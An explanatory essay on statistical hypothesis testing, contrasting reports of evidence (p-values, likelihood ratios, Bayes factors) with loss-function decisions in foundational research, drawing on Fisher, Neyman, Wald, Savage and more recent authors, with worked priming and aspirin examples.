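# Whether statisticians should make decisions in foundational research, and how this bears on loss-function accounts of hypothesis testing

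## Hypothesis tests, evidence and loss functions

Statistical hypothesis testing is a family of methods that use data to judge between two rival claims about the world. Scientists in most fields use it, but statisticians have disagreed for decades about what its results mean. Some read a test result as a statement about evidence, while others read it as a decision that should be judged by the consequences of a mistake. The disagreement is hardest to settle for foundational research, often called basic or pure research, which aims to establish whether a claim about the world is true without specifying a particular use.

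Suppose psychologists have timed people as they respond to words, sometimes after a related word (a "prime") and sometimes without one. They want to know whether the prime changes response times at all, but they have no particular plans for using the answer. Should their statistician declare that there is an effect, or report only how strong the evidence for one is?

Whether statisticians should make decisions in foundational research is still an open question. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) reports a 2019 proposal by the economist Charles Manski to replace hypothesis testing with statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The paper responds that scientists should decide for themselves, according to their circumstances, and that decision theory need not replace significance testing. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing what a test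 and a measure of evidence each do, and what a loss function adds to them.

### Tests and their errors

A test compares two hypotheses. H0 is usually the claim that there is no effect, and H1 the claim that there is one. In the laboratory's case, H0 is the claim that the prime makes no difference to response times. At the end of the test, the researcher either declares H1 (called "rejecting H0" in textbooks) or does not.

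The researcher can therefore make two kinds of error. A false claim, or type I error, means declaring H1 when H0 is true, and its probability is called alpha. A missed effect, or type II error, means failing to declare H1 when H1 is true, and its probability is called beta. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter standard for declaring an effect produces fewer false claims but more missed effects.

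Many researchers use p-values to test hypotheses. The American Statistical Association (2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as its observed value. The model is usually H0, and the researcher declares an effect when the p-value falls below a conventional cut-off such as 0.05.

A p-value is a probability of data, not of a hypothesis, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. Cousins (2018) gives an example in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, written for particle physicists. A theory predicts three events on average in an experiment with no background noise, and the experiment records none. The chance of seeing nothing is about 5% if the theory is true and 100% if it is false. This does not mean that the theory has a 5% chance of being true. A physicist who gave the theory a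 probability of 99.9% beforehand should still give it about 98%, while one who began at 50% should now give it slightly under 5%.

### Odds and the Bayes factor

The two physicists saw the same data and ended in different places because they started in different places. Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief, keeps the starting point and the data apart. The prior odds are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0 before the data; the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. What connects them is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under H1 than under H0:

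posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

In the physics example, if H1 is the claim that the theory is false, the Bayes factor is 1/0.05 = 20 for both physicists. Rouder, Haaf and Vandekerckhove (2018), in *Bayesian inference for psychology, part IV*, describe the Bayes factor as the strength of the evidence because it measures how far the data should move a person's beliefs, wherever those beliefs began. *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026) likewise calls the Bayes factor a somewhat more objective measure because it does not depend on the prior probability of H0.

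The Bayes factor depends somewhat on what H1 predicts, and "there is an effect" predicts nothing until someone says how large an effect to expect. Rouder and colleagues work through a case with 40 observations and an observed effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The Bayes factor is 2.8 if H1 predicts mostly small effects and 1.7 if it allows for much larger ones. They consider this much variation ordinary, and the evidence for an effect is slight in either case.

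A Bayes factor also does not give the probability of a hypothesis by itself. *With Bayesian estimation one can get all that Bayes factors offer* gives an example with a Bayes factor of 10 and prior odds of 10 to 90, which make the posterior odds 100 to 90. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 53% for H1, so H1 is only a little more probable than H0. When the prior odds are even, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, and the probability of H0 is 1/(1 + Bayes factor), as *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes.

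### From evidence to a decision

Cousins says that physicists need to know more than a theory's posterior probability to decide whether to issue a press release or plan the next experiment on the assumption that the theory is true. Even if the probability is 99%, they also need to know how bad each error would be.

A loss function assigns a number to how bad each possible action is under each possible state of the world. The actions, the states and the loss function make up a decision problem. A test has two actions and two states, so its loss function fits in a two-by-two table.

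| | H0 is true | H1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Declare H1 | false-claim loss | 0 |
| Do not declare H1 | 0 | missed-effect loss |

The table gives each decision's loss relative to the best decision in the same state of the world, so correct decisions have a loss of zero even if they have bad consequences. Schwaferts (2022), in *Improving Practical Relevance of Bayes Factors*, calls this the regret form. The table has no row for withholding judgment, which would need its own losses.

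Bayesian decision theory tells the researcher to take the action with the lower expected loss, where an expected loss is each possible loss multiplied by its probability and then summed. With two zeros in the table, only one term survives for each action:

expected loss of declaring H1 = false-claim loss × P(H0 given the data)

expected loss of not declaring H1 = missed-effect loss × P(H1 given the data)

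The researcher should declare H1 when the first quantity is smaller than the second. Dividing both sides by the missed-effect loss and by P(H0 given the data) turns this condition into

P(H1 given the data) / P(H0 given the data) > false-claim loss / missed-effect loss

On the left are the posterior odds. On the right is the loss ratio, k, which states how many times worse a false claim is than a missed effect. So the rule is to declare H1 when the posterior odds exceed k. Since the two probabilities add up to one, the same rule in terms of probability is to declare H1 when

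P(H1 given the data) > k / (1 + k)

If the two sides are equal, either action is acceptable. The units of loss don't affect the decision, so losses of 19 and 1 lead to the same decisions as losses of 1,900 and 100. To apply the rule directly to a Bayes factor, a researcher can divide k by the prior odds and declare H1 when the Bayes factor is larger than the result.

The derivation starts from observed data, whereas alpha and beta describe how a test performs before anyone sees the data. At that earlier stage, the average loss of a test is the false-claim loss times alpha times the prior probability of H0, plus the missed-effect loss times beta times the prior probability of H1. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) restates the standard result that choosing the action with the lower expected loss for each set of data also minimizes that average. A user of classical tests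 can therefore also account for losses by moving the cut-off. *Statistical Significance Revisited* credits this idea to Wonnacott, who argued in 1986 that the threshold of a significance test can reflect the potential losses from the two errors.

### One body of evidence, two decisions

Suppose the priming laboratory starts with prior odds of 1, considering an effect as likely as not, and obtains a Bayes factor of 6. The posterior odds are then 6, so the probability of H1 is 6/7 (about 0.857) and that of H0 is 1/7 (about 0.143).

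Let the laboratory first treat both errors as equally bad, so that k = 1. The threshold is 1/2, and 0.857 is well above it. The laboratory declares an effect. (This is the "0–1 loss" of the statistical literature, under which, as *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* puts the rule, one rejects H0 if its posterior probability is at most one half.)

Now suppose a false claim is 19 times as bad as a missed effect. With k = 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95, and the probability of H1 is only 0.857. If the loss from a missed effect is 1, the expected loss is 19 × 0.143, about 2.71, for declaring H1 and 0.857 for not declaring it, so the laboratory does not declare an effect.

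The evidence is the same in both cases, with a Bayes factor of 6 and an unchanged probability that the effect exists. The decision changes when the loss ratio k passes 6, the value of the posterior odds, and analysing the same data further can't show whether k is above or below 6.

Prior odds can also change the decision. If the laboratory had started with odds of 9 to 1 against an effect, the same Bayes factor would have given H1 a probability of only 40%, too low to declare an effect even with k = 1. To declare an effect with k = 19, the laboratory would have needed a prior probability for H1 above 76%. Anyone who wants to act on a Bayes factor therefore also needs prior odds and losses. The dispute over foundational research is mainly about the losses.

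### Aspirin and the laboratory

In some research the losses are easy to describe. Suppose doctors are deciding whether to give aspirin to people who have never had a heart attack. H1 is the claim that aspirin prevents enough heart attacks to be worth giving, and H0 is the claim that the benefit is negligible. If the doctors wrongly accept H1, patients will take a daily drug that does them no good and risk side effects, chiefly bleeding. If they miss a real benefit, some patients will have heart attacks that aspirin would have prevented.

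Di Leo, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Antithrombotic Therapy in Primary and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Artery Disease*, report a meta-analysis of 13 aspirin trials with 164,225 participants. There was one fewer cardiovascular event (a cardiovascular death, a nonfatal heart attack or a nonfatal stroke) for every 241 people who took aspirin, and one more major bleed for every 210. On those averages, a person who thinks a major bleed is as bad as a cardiovascular event would do slightly better to decline aspirin. Taking it becomes the better choice if they think a cardiovascular event is more than about 1.15 times as bad (241 divided by 210).

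The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), a recommendation to American doctors, allows for that kind of difference. For people aged 40 to 59 with at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, it finds a small net benefit and makes the decision an individual one. Patients may choose to start if they care more about avoiding a heart attack or stroke, or not to if they care more about the risk of bleeding or the burden of a daily pill. (It recommends against starting for people aged 60 and over.) Two patients can therefore accept all the trial results and choose differently, as the laboratory did at k = 1 and k = 19.

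The decision also determines what should count as an effect. Schwaferts calls an effect practically relevant when it is large enough to make the second action better than the first, so the boundary between H0 and H1 depends on the actions being compared. In the aspirin case, that boundary is the smallest benefit that would justify the bleeding.

The priming laboratory has no such line. Rouder and colleagues observe that psychological theories rarely predict the size of an effect. They know of no theory of Stroop interference (the delay in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells another colour) that predicts whether it will be 20 milliseconds or 200. The theories do address whether an effect exists. The laboratory can easily name its two possible errors, but it is much harder to say what would follow from either, or for whom. Schwaferts considers the loss function a serious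 difficulty even in applied work, because the researcher has to reduce many considerations, some barely known, to a single precise number.

Researchers in pure science can sometimes say a little about k. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) takes as its guiding example the view that refuting a valid scientific theory does much more harm than failing to reject an invalid one. If the theory is H0, this view puts k well above 1. But k could still be 3 or 30, and a laboratory with posterior odds of 6 would decide differently under those two values. Particle physicists mostly do without a value for k. Cousins writes that they traditionally stop well short of formal decision calculations when communicating their results.

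Statisticians and scientists have given three main answers to whether decisions should be made in foundational research. Rouder and colleagues would have researchers report the Bayes factor and leave any decision to those who need to make one. They write that "refraining from making decisions strikes us as advantageous in most contexts". James Berger and Robert Wolpert, in a 1988 passage that Schwaferts quotes, hold that an inference of any value must somehow be used, and that this leads back to decision theory. John Tukey held that researchers may draw conclusions without regard to the consequences of accepting them, and accept those conclusions until unusually strong contrary evidence appears.

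## The case for reporting evidence and leaving the decision to others

Rouder and colleagues take one side of an old dispute when they advise researchers to refrain from decisions. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who did most to popularize significance testing, complained in 1955 that some of his colleagues treated scientific tests as if they were factory inspections.

The inspection he had in mind is acceptance sampling. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory*, gives the usual example of a lamp manufacturer who tests a few lamps from a batch and must then decide whether to market the batch. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the two kinds of error, discussed this sort of problem in 1936, and Abraham Wald used it again in his 1950 book on statistical decision theory. It is a complete decision problem because there are two actions, the batch is either good or bad,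 and the manufacturer can work out what it costs to scrap good lamps or sell bad ones.

Fisher objected to using acceptance sampling as a model for science, though he had nothing against it in factories and wrote that he was thankful for it whenever he travelled by air. In the paper's summary, which Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2018) reproduces, he attributes the reading of scientific tests as "decisions" to "several misapprehensions". He held that scientific inference has no place for a cost function because, while a manufacturer can put a price on a mistake, nobody can foresee what will follow if a scientific advance comes this year rather than later.

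He also thought that the probability of a missed effect made little sense outside the factory. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, quotes his argument that H0 alone does not determine this probability, because it depends on how closely the rival hypothesis resembles H0. A priming study that would almost always detect an effect of 50 milliseconds might usually miss one of 5 milliseconds. The hypothesis "there is an effect" includes both, so it does not determine a single probability of a miss.

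Neyman replied the next year, in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without alternatives to H0 and both kinds of error. He also answered Fisher's suggestion that Wald did not understand experimental design by counting the pages of Wald's book that mention experiments or experimenters, which came to 58 out of 167. Later practice has mostly followed Neyman on missed effects. Researchers now calculate the chance of missing an effect for whatever sizes they consider plausible, and Lehmann describes the idea as fairly generally accepted.

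Fisher's record is mixed too. He once advised readers of his tables that they would not often go astray with a conventional line at 0.05, but later insisted that no scientist uses a fixed level in all circumstances. Pearson said that he and Neyman had always agreed with Fisher that a scientific test is "a means of learning". The two sides were closer in practice than their language suggests. None of this affects Fisher's point about costs, which is the most important one for foundational research.

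### Rozeboom on degrees of belief

The psychologist William Rozeboom had a different complaint, that a verdict is the wrong kind of result for an experiment. In *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test*, Rozeboom (1960) imagines a graduate student, Igor Hopewell, testing whether a procedure helps animals or people learn. The dominant theory predicts no improvement, and a rival theory predicts an improvement of 10 units. Hopewell observes an improvement of 8.5 units, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 5.

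His result of 8.5 is 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is below the conventional cut-off of 2.09 for his sample, so he must report that the experiment supports the dominant theory. But the result is only 0.3 standard errors from the rival theory's prediction. If Hopewell had made the rival theory his null hypothesis, it would have passed the test by a much wider margin. A likelihood ratio compares the two theories directly by dividing the probability of the data under one by the probability under the other. For Hopewell's numbers, it is about 4 in favour of the rival.

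Rozeboom argues that "the primary aim of a scientific experiment is not to precipitate decisions" but to adjust how strongly one believes a hypothesis. He compares the scientist to a gambler who can only be certain that a horse will win or certain that it will lose. The gambler will accept terrible odds when certain the horse will win and turn down excellent odds when certain it will lose. So even someone who has to act is better off with a degree of belief than with a verdict.

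Rozeboom accepted that scientists make decisions, such as whether to publish and which theories to work on. But he distinguished the scientist from the science, which he regarded as a body of probable knowledge, not a collection of past decisions. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already claimed that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. Rozeboom added that the usual significance test would be a poor decision procedure anyway, since it takes no account of how good or bad the outcomes are.

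### What the data can settle

One could reply to Rozeboom that stating a degree of belief is itself a decision. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), the statistician David Cox was willing to grant this if "decision" is understood broadly enough. But he argued that decision theory begins with a list of options already drawn up, whereas a large part of inference is working out which statements are worth making and exactly what they mean.

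The priming laboratory must do this work. Its most useful statement might concern the average effect, the share of people who show any effect, or the range of effects that fit the data. A loss function over "declare an effect" and "do not declare an effect" does not help the laboratory choose among these. A decision theorist can add them to the list of options only after somebody has thought of them.

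Cox's argument leaves open what a report of evidence should contain. Rozeboom wanted it to give the probability of the hypothesis, which requires prior odds as well as data. In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), Richard Royall, a statistician who defended likelihood ratios as the measure of evidence, distinguished three questions: what evidence the data provide for one hypothesis over another, what one should now believe, and what one should now do.

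Royall explained the difference with a medical test. Suppose a test is positive for 95% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. A positive result is then 47.5 times as probable if the patient has the disease, which makes it strong evidence of disease. But if one person in a thousand has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 4.5% chance of having it, and the doctor should believe the patient is probably healthy. Treatment is still the better choice if leaving the disease untreated is more than about 21 times as bad as treating a healthy person.

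All three answers are correct, but only the 47.5 comes from the data and the two hypotheses alone. Royall therefore thought it was the part a statistician could report on behalf of everyone.

Likelihood ratios also give some protection against error without requiring anyone to make a decision. If H0 is true, the probability of obtaining a ratio of 20 or more in favour of a specified H1 is at most 1 in 20. This is because every data set that gives such a ratio is at least 20 times as probable under H1 as under H0, and the total probability of those data sets under H1 cannot be more than 1.

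### The position today

Rouder and colleagues give the Bayes factor the role that Royall gave the likelihood ratio. They consider it ideal for scientific communication because readers can understand it as odds without further qualification. In their view, researchers do not need an official cut-off for Bayes factors, just as people do not need one for "big" odds. A researcher who feels compelled to decide can still apply the rule with k.

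Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, also separate inference from decision. Some researchers claim a discovery whenever the Bayes factor is above 10. Schad and colleagues call this an unprincipled convention and argue that a principled claim of discovery needs a utility function (a loss function with the sign reversed, so that higher numbers are better). On this view, a laboratory can publish its Bayes factor and readers can apply their own utilities.

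Particle physicists, who seldom make formal decision calculations, already work largely this way. Cousins still wants them to know the outline of decision theory, partly so that they don't confuse making an inference with making a decision.

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) take a more mixed view in *Abandon Statistical Significance*. They want no thresholds in research reports, whether for p-values, Bayes factors or anything else. They include pure research in this, and give the example of comparing how two drugs work rather than how well they work. They say researchers should report estimates and uncertainties, and that inconclusive results can motivate further studies. But they recommend an explicit analysis of costs and benefits when a regulator or a business has to choose.

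One of the paper's co-authors, the statistician Andrew Gelman, has since shown how different such an analysis is from a significance test. In the example that Gelman gives in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, a company can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Before running an experiment, the company expects a benefit of zero on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The best estimate after the experiment is the experimental result shrunk somewhat towards zero, and the company should adopt when that exceeds the cost:

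experimental estimate > cost × (1 + (standard error / prior standard deviation)²)

With a standard error of $10,000, the company should adopt if the experiment gives an estimate above $10,100. A test that requires an estimate of at least two standard errors would set the threshold at $20,000, so an estimate of $15,000 would fail the test but still justify adoption. If the standard error were $4,000, however, an estimate of $9,000 would pass the test even though the company would expect to lose money by adopting.

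Gelman's rule depends on the size of the benefit, unlike a two-by-two loss table, which depends only on which hypothesis is true. He thinks such a table makes little sense for business decisions because it treats a gain of a billion dollars as no better than a gain of 50 cents. He sees no need to accept or reject scientific hypotheses, so he doesn't consider decision analysis particularly relevant to them.

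### Three arguments and how far they go

Defenders of evidence reports tend to run together three arguments that support rather different conclusions.

One argument for reporting the evidence is that a yes/no verdict discards information. It does, and the loss can be serious. Suppose two laboratories independently study the same priming effect, and each gets a Bayes factor of 6. Suppose also that H1 names a particular effect size, so that the two Bayes factors multiply. With even prior odds and k = 19, neither laboratory declares an effect, because 6 is less than 19. Readers can multiply the Bayes factors to get 36, which is well above 19, but only if the laboratories report them and not just the verdicts.

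Verdicts also exaggerate differences between results. If one laboratory estimates an effect of 25 milliseconds and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the first result is statistically significant. Yet the difference between them is 15 milliseconds with a standard error of about 14, so chance alone could easily produce it. McShane and colleagues cite earlier work showing that applied researchers often miss this point.

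It follows that a laboratory should not publish a verdict instead of its evidence, but it could publish both. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, who hosted Gelman's post, raises a further difficulty. It seems to her that even calling a result "inconclusive" requires a threshold. Gelman admits some tension, because he checks his own models in a way that resembles significance testing, but he says he uses the outcome as one piece of information and not as a cut-off. That seems a fair reply for a cautious description such as "weak evidence", which readers can check against the numbers. It is less convincing when the researcher discards a model because of the check.

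A second argument is that readers have different priors and losses. For example, two people might read the priming laboratory's report of a Bayes factor of 6. A colleague is deciding whether to run a short follow-up study that would be worthwhile only if the effect exists. A textbook author is deciding whether to present the effect as established, and is both more sceptical than the colleague and more worried about making a false claim.

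| | Colleague | Textbook author |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1/2 |
| Posterior odds after a Bayes factor of 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Probability of H1 | 86% | 75% |
| Loss ratio k | 2 | 9 |
| Bayes factor needed to act | more than 2 | more than 18 |
| Decision | run the study | leave the effect out |

Both readers reason correctly from the same report. If the laboratory had published only "we found an effect", the textbook author could not have known that the evidence fell short of what the book required. Publishing only "we did not find an effect" would have been equally unhelpful to the colleague.

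This is a strong reason to publish the Bayes factor, but it is not specific to foundational research. Patients considering aspirin also differ in what they fear, yet aspirin trials still involve decisions. The argument also depends on somebody making a decision. It shows that the laboratory should not decide for everyone, but the laboratory can still make its own decisions.

The remaining argument is that in foundational research nobody has specified an action. It combines Fisher's point about costs with Cox's point about options, and it goes further than the other two arguments. Without an action, a loss function has nothing to measure, and a verdict is pointless rather than incomplete. This is also the only one of the three arguments that applies to the priming laboratory but not to the lamp factory.

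The claim that foundational research contains no decisions is also the easiest to dispute. The laboratory must at least choose what to write in its paper and what to study next, and Rozeboom's own list of scientists' decisions includes such choices. James Berger and Robert Wolpert would add that an inference nobody uses has no value. A defender can reply that deciding to run another study is not the same as deciding that the effect exists. This seems right, since the colleague in the table can run the follow-up without declaring anything. But a defender who says this accepts that foundational research involves decisions, and claims only that researchers do not have to decide that H1 is true.

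### When measures of evidence disagree

All of this assumes that there is such a thing as "the evidence" for a laboratory to report. In fact the usual measures can disagree badly. Take a priming study whose average effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, and suppose that it had either 40 participants or 10,000. The Bayes factors below come from the formula that Rouder and colleagues give for this kind of study:

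Bayes factor = exp(½ × z² × nw² / (1 + nw²)) / √(1 + nw²)

Here z is the number of standard errors from zero, n is the number of participants, and w describes how widely H1's predictions are spread around zero, in standard deviations of the participants' scores. The table uses w = 1.

| | 40 participants | 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Likelihood ratio, best-fitting effect against no effect | 23 | 23 |
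| Bayes factor | 3.3 | 0.23 |

The p-value and the likelihood ratio are the same in both studies, but the Bayes factor slightly favours an effect in the small study and favours no effect by more than 4 to 1 in the large one. The observed effect in the large study is only 0.025 standard deviations, which H0 predicts better than an H1 that mostly predicts much larger effects. Cousins warns physicists that Bayesian and frequentist tests can seem to reach opposite conclusions even with unlimited data.

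The Bayes factor also depends on the choice of w. The value of 1.7 that Rouder and colleagues obtained with w = 1 would become odds of about 55 to 1 for H0 if w were 100. McShane and colleagues point out that p-values also depend on choices, including the statistical model, the test, and which data to exclude. Schad and colleagues note that for complicated models, researchers have to approximate the Bayes factor by simulation. If the simulation is too short, the answer changes each time it is run.

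Defenders can reasonably reply that the measures disagree because they measure different things. A p-value compares the data with H0 and takes no account of what H1 predicts. The likelihood ratio of 23 compares H0 with the effect that best fits the data, and Royall's guarantee about misleading evidence does not cover a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data. Anyone who wants to know how the data bear on two hypotheses stated in advance can disregard both measures.

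Rouder and colleagues answer that the choice of w is part of the hypothesis, and that nobody believes in priming effects of 100 standard deviations. They consider values from about 0.2 to 1 reasonable in psychology. They argue that the Bayes factor varies less within that range than results already do when researchers change the stimuli or participants.

I think the reply succeeds on one point and fails on another.

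The researcher still has to choose w, so no number in the report is purely evidence. But choosing w means deciding what H1 predicts, not how bad an error would be, so the laboratory can do it without a loss function. Readers who have the estimate, its standard error and the number of participants can also put a different w into the formula.

Suppose the priming laboratory's Bayes factor of 6 came from 40 participants with w = 1. For values of w from 0.2 to 1, the Bayes factor is between 6 and a little over 9. The colleague needed more than 2 and the textbook author needed more than 18, so neither would change their decision. A reader who needed 8 would have to choose a value of w before deciding.

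## The case that every inference is a decision

Neyman thought that a lamp manufacturer and a scientist could use the same theory of testing, while Fisher thought that factory inspection was the wrong model for science. Neyman called his view inductive behaviour. *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* (Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2025), a review of how economists use decision theory, quotes a 1957 paper in which he applied this view equally to studies with an immediate practical purpose and to those done "for the sake of scientific curiosity".

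### Neyman's inductive behaviour

In 1933, Neyman and Pearson looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" with regard to hypotheses. They wanted rules that would seldom lead to error in the long run, though they did not hope to know whether each separate hypothesis was true. A test is a rule of this kind that pairs every possible result with an action, and the researcher chooses it before seeing the data.

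Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses with alpha at 5% and beta at 20%. If 500 of the tested effects are real, the laboratory can expect 25 false claims and 100 missed effects, or 125 errors. If only 100 are real, it can expect 45 false claims and 20 missed effects, or 65 errors. Whatever the mix, between 5% and 20% of its tests will be wrong in the long run, and the laboratory can work this out without knowing the prior odds.

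However, when only 100 effects are real, the laboratory declares 125 effects, and 45 of those claims (36%) are false. The laboratory therefore can't determine from the error rates alone how strongly to believe any one of its claims. Rozeboom wanted an experiment to supply that degree of belief, but Neyman was not trying to do so.

Neyman found a good example of inductive behaviour in the work of Fisher and his followers. Their field trials tested several fertilizers at once, such as nitrogen and phosphate. Fertilizers interact when the effect of one depends on the presence of another. Neyman pointed out that when a test showed no significant interaction, Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates proceeded as if there were none and summarized each fertilizer by its average effect. Yates wrote that the averages "may be taken" as the appropriate measures. Neyman asked whether this was inductive reasoning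 or a decision to take a certain action. He had also shown that in trials with only three replications, missed interactions could mislead researchers far more often than the significance level suggested.

The action in this example is choosing how to analyse an experiment, which could come up in any laboratory. Neyman described a similar choice of his own in a 1976 paper that Mayo excerpts in *Neyman*. He and a colleague were studying a programme to help low-income families buy homes, and their tests suggested that the experimental and control groups were not comparable. They "decided to act on the assumption (or concluded)" that this was so, and analysed the data in other ways. Neyman said he used the words "decision" and "conclusion" whenever they came in handy.

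Mayo thinks the picture of Neyman as purely behavioural is largely a fable, because he used tests to learn from data in his applied work. One of her readers replied by quoting the 1933 passage. The housing study supports Mayo's account of how Neyman worked, but the reader has a point about how Neyman justified that work. The Bayesian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that "inductive behaviour" had been little more than a slogan for Neyman, and that Wald made it much more substantial.

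### Wald's general theory

Wald's 1950 theory adds data to a decision problem. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible data set, and the rule's risk in a given state of the world is the average loss from following it.

A test is the special case with two actions. If a false claim and a missed effect each have a loss of 1, the risk is alpha when H0 is true and beta when H1 is true. Estimation is also a choice of action, with every possible number as an option. If a laboratory reports an average priming effect of 12 milliseconds when the true average is 15, and the loss is the squared distance from the truth, the laboratory's loss is 9.

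Since the risk depends on the unknown state of the world, a researcher without prior odds needs another way to compare rules, such as the minimax criterion, which selects the rule with the smallest worst-case risk. Researchers can also use this criterion to work out what losses would justify a conventional test. They often plan experiments with alpha at 5% and beta at 20% for the smallest effect they want to detect. If a false claim has a loss of k and a missed effect has a loss of 1, the two risks are 0.05k and 0.20. A minimax test makes them equal, because otherwise moving the cut-off would reduce the larger one, so k is 4. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the convention as implying that researchers, editors and funders treat a false claim as four times as bad as a missed effect.

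This gives a clear meaning to the claim that a loss function is always at work, but it doesn't identify a unique one. Armstrong and colleagues also report a calculation in which the loss from choosing the wrong treatment grows with the difference between the treatments. The 5% cut-off is then justified if each unit of harm from adopting a worse treatment counts 102.4 times as much as each unit of benefit lost by rejecting a better one. The same test therefore fits a ratio of 4 with one kind of loss and a ratio of about 102 with another. We can't infer from a researcher's use of the 5% cut-off which losses they have in mind, or whether they have considered losses at all.

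### Savage and Lindley

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave a reason why people should have loss functions. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rational choice behaves as if they had prior probabilities and a loss function, and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. Some later writers, beginning with Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, disputed the axioms. But even someone who accepts them can question whether a researcher reporting evidence is choosing between actions in the sense the theorem requires.

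Savage applied his ideas to scientific publication. He imagined a researcher acting on behalf of all the specialists in a field, who hold different opinions about the hypothesis. The researcher uses a minimax rule and, on publishing, tells them which action they can now agree on, insofar as they have to act together.

The conventional test shows how this could work. Suppose all the specialists accept that k = 4, and that any real effect is just large enough for the test to have a beta of 20%. A specialist who gives H0 a probability of p expects an average loss of

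p × 4 × 0.05 + (1 − p) × 1 × 0.20 = 0.20

The answer is 0.20 for every value of p, so the specialists can agree on the test in advance even if they disagree completely about the hypothesis, provided they all find a loss of 0.20 acceptable.

The specialists may no longer agree once they see the result. The test gives a positive result 80% of the time if the effect is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 16. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 100 now has odds of 0.16, far below the 4 needed to declare H1, and would rather withdraw from the agreement. Savage discussed this problem and did not expect every group to accept the minimax rule. His argument also requires the specialists to have the same losses, so it would not work for the colleague and the textbook author who read the priming report, because their loss ratios were 2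 and 9.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave Bayesians a different reason to distrust fixed cut-offs. In a 1957 paper, which Robert (2013) discusses in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, he pointed out that a result significant at the 5% level does not mean the same thing in a small sample as in a large one. For example, the priming studies with 40 and 10,000 participants had the same p-value but Bayes factors of 3.3 and 0.23. A Bayesian with even prior odds would declare an effect in the large study only if k were below 0.23.

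So a researcher with even prior odds who declares an effect in that case, because the result passes the 5% cut-off, acts as if a false claim were less than a quarter as bad as a missed effect. The usual error rates imply the reverse, a k of 4, which makes a false claim four times as bad as a missed effect. Anyone who intends to decide therefore has good reason to state k openly, although this does not show that a researcher has to decide. Lindley and Savage made a related argument about error rates, which Birnbaum criticized.

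### Does an inference have to be used?

Berger and Wolpert argue more generally, in the passage that Schwaferts quotes, that inference in any sense of the word must somehow be used if it is to have any value. Using an inference means acting on it, so if they are right, no kind of inference falls outside decision theory.

Someone who values knowledge for its own sake could reject Berger and Wolpert's premise that a useless inference has no value. But even if the premise is right, it implies only that somebody must eventually use the result, not that the researcher must treat it as a decision now.

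In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) recalls that in 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo compared economists with astronomers, who cannot interfere with what they study. Manski adds that before space flight, an astronomer's model of a solar system could have had no practical impact on decisions. Engineers later used models of our own solar system to plan spacecraft paths. The astronomers of 1943 could not have listed those engineers' options or losses, but their models were still useful.

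Likewise, the colleague and the textbook author could both act on the priming laboratory's Bayes factor, although the laboratory did not know either reader's k. If Berger and Wolpert are right that inferences are valuable because people use them, that is a good reason to publish the Bayes factor.

A decision theorist can reply that writing a report is also an action, and that its loss comes from the bad decisions readers make because of it. This is a legitimate decision problem, but it differs from choosing whether to declare H1. Armstrong and colleagues describe a model by Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro in which readers with different priors or losses use the same report. The best report for such an audience can differ from the best single decision.

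Loss functions are harder to avoid when there is little room to report results. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a model by Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy in which a journal has to weigh the value of a result against the attention it takes from readers. The journal's best policy is to publish results that pass a one-sided test, with a cut-off that depends partly on the weight given to readers' attention. A laboratory that can report its estimate, standard error and Bayes factor in a paper doesn't face this trade-off.

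### Robert on drawing the line

The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert is concerned with researchers who do accept or reject a hypothesis. Robert argues that people test a hypothesis because they had a precise question before they saw the data, and because the answer will affect what they do next. They must therefore consider how bad a wrong answer would be, and this determines where the line between acceptance and rejection should fall. He regards testing as a way to choose a course of action, and not as an attempt to uncover the truth. (The philosopher Richard Rudner, in a passage quoted by Jeffrey (1956), argued similarly that scientists make value judgements when they accept hypotheses.)

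Robert uses this argument against severe testing, which Mayo developed with the econometrician Aris Spanos. After rejecting H0, a severe tester works out how large an effect the data support. Suppose a laboratory observes a priming effect of 25 milliseconds with a standard error of 10, and sets a severity threshold of 0.9. The data then support the claim that the effect is larger than about 12 milliseconds, because a true effect of 12 would have produced an observed effect below 25 about 90% of the time.

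The severe tester must then judge whether 12 milliseconds is large enough to matter. Robert replies that this judgement requires a loss function, even if the tester never mentions one.

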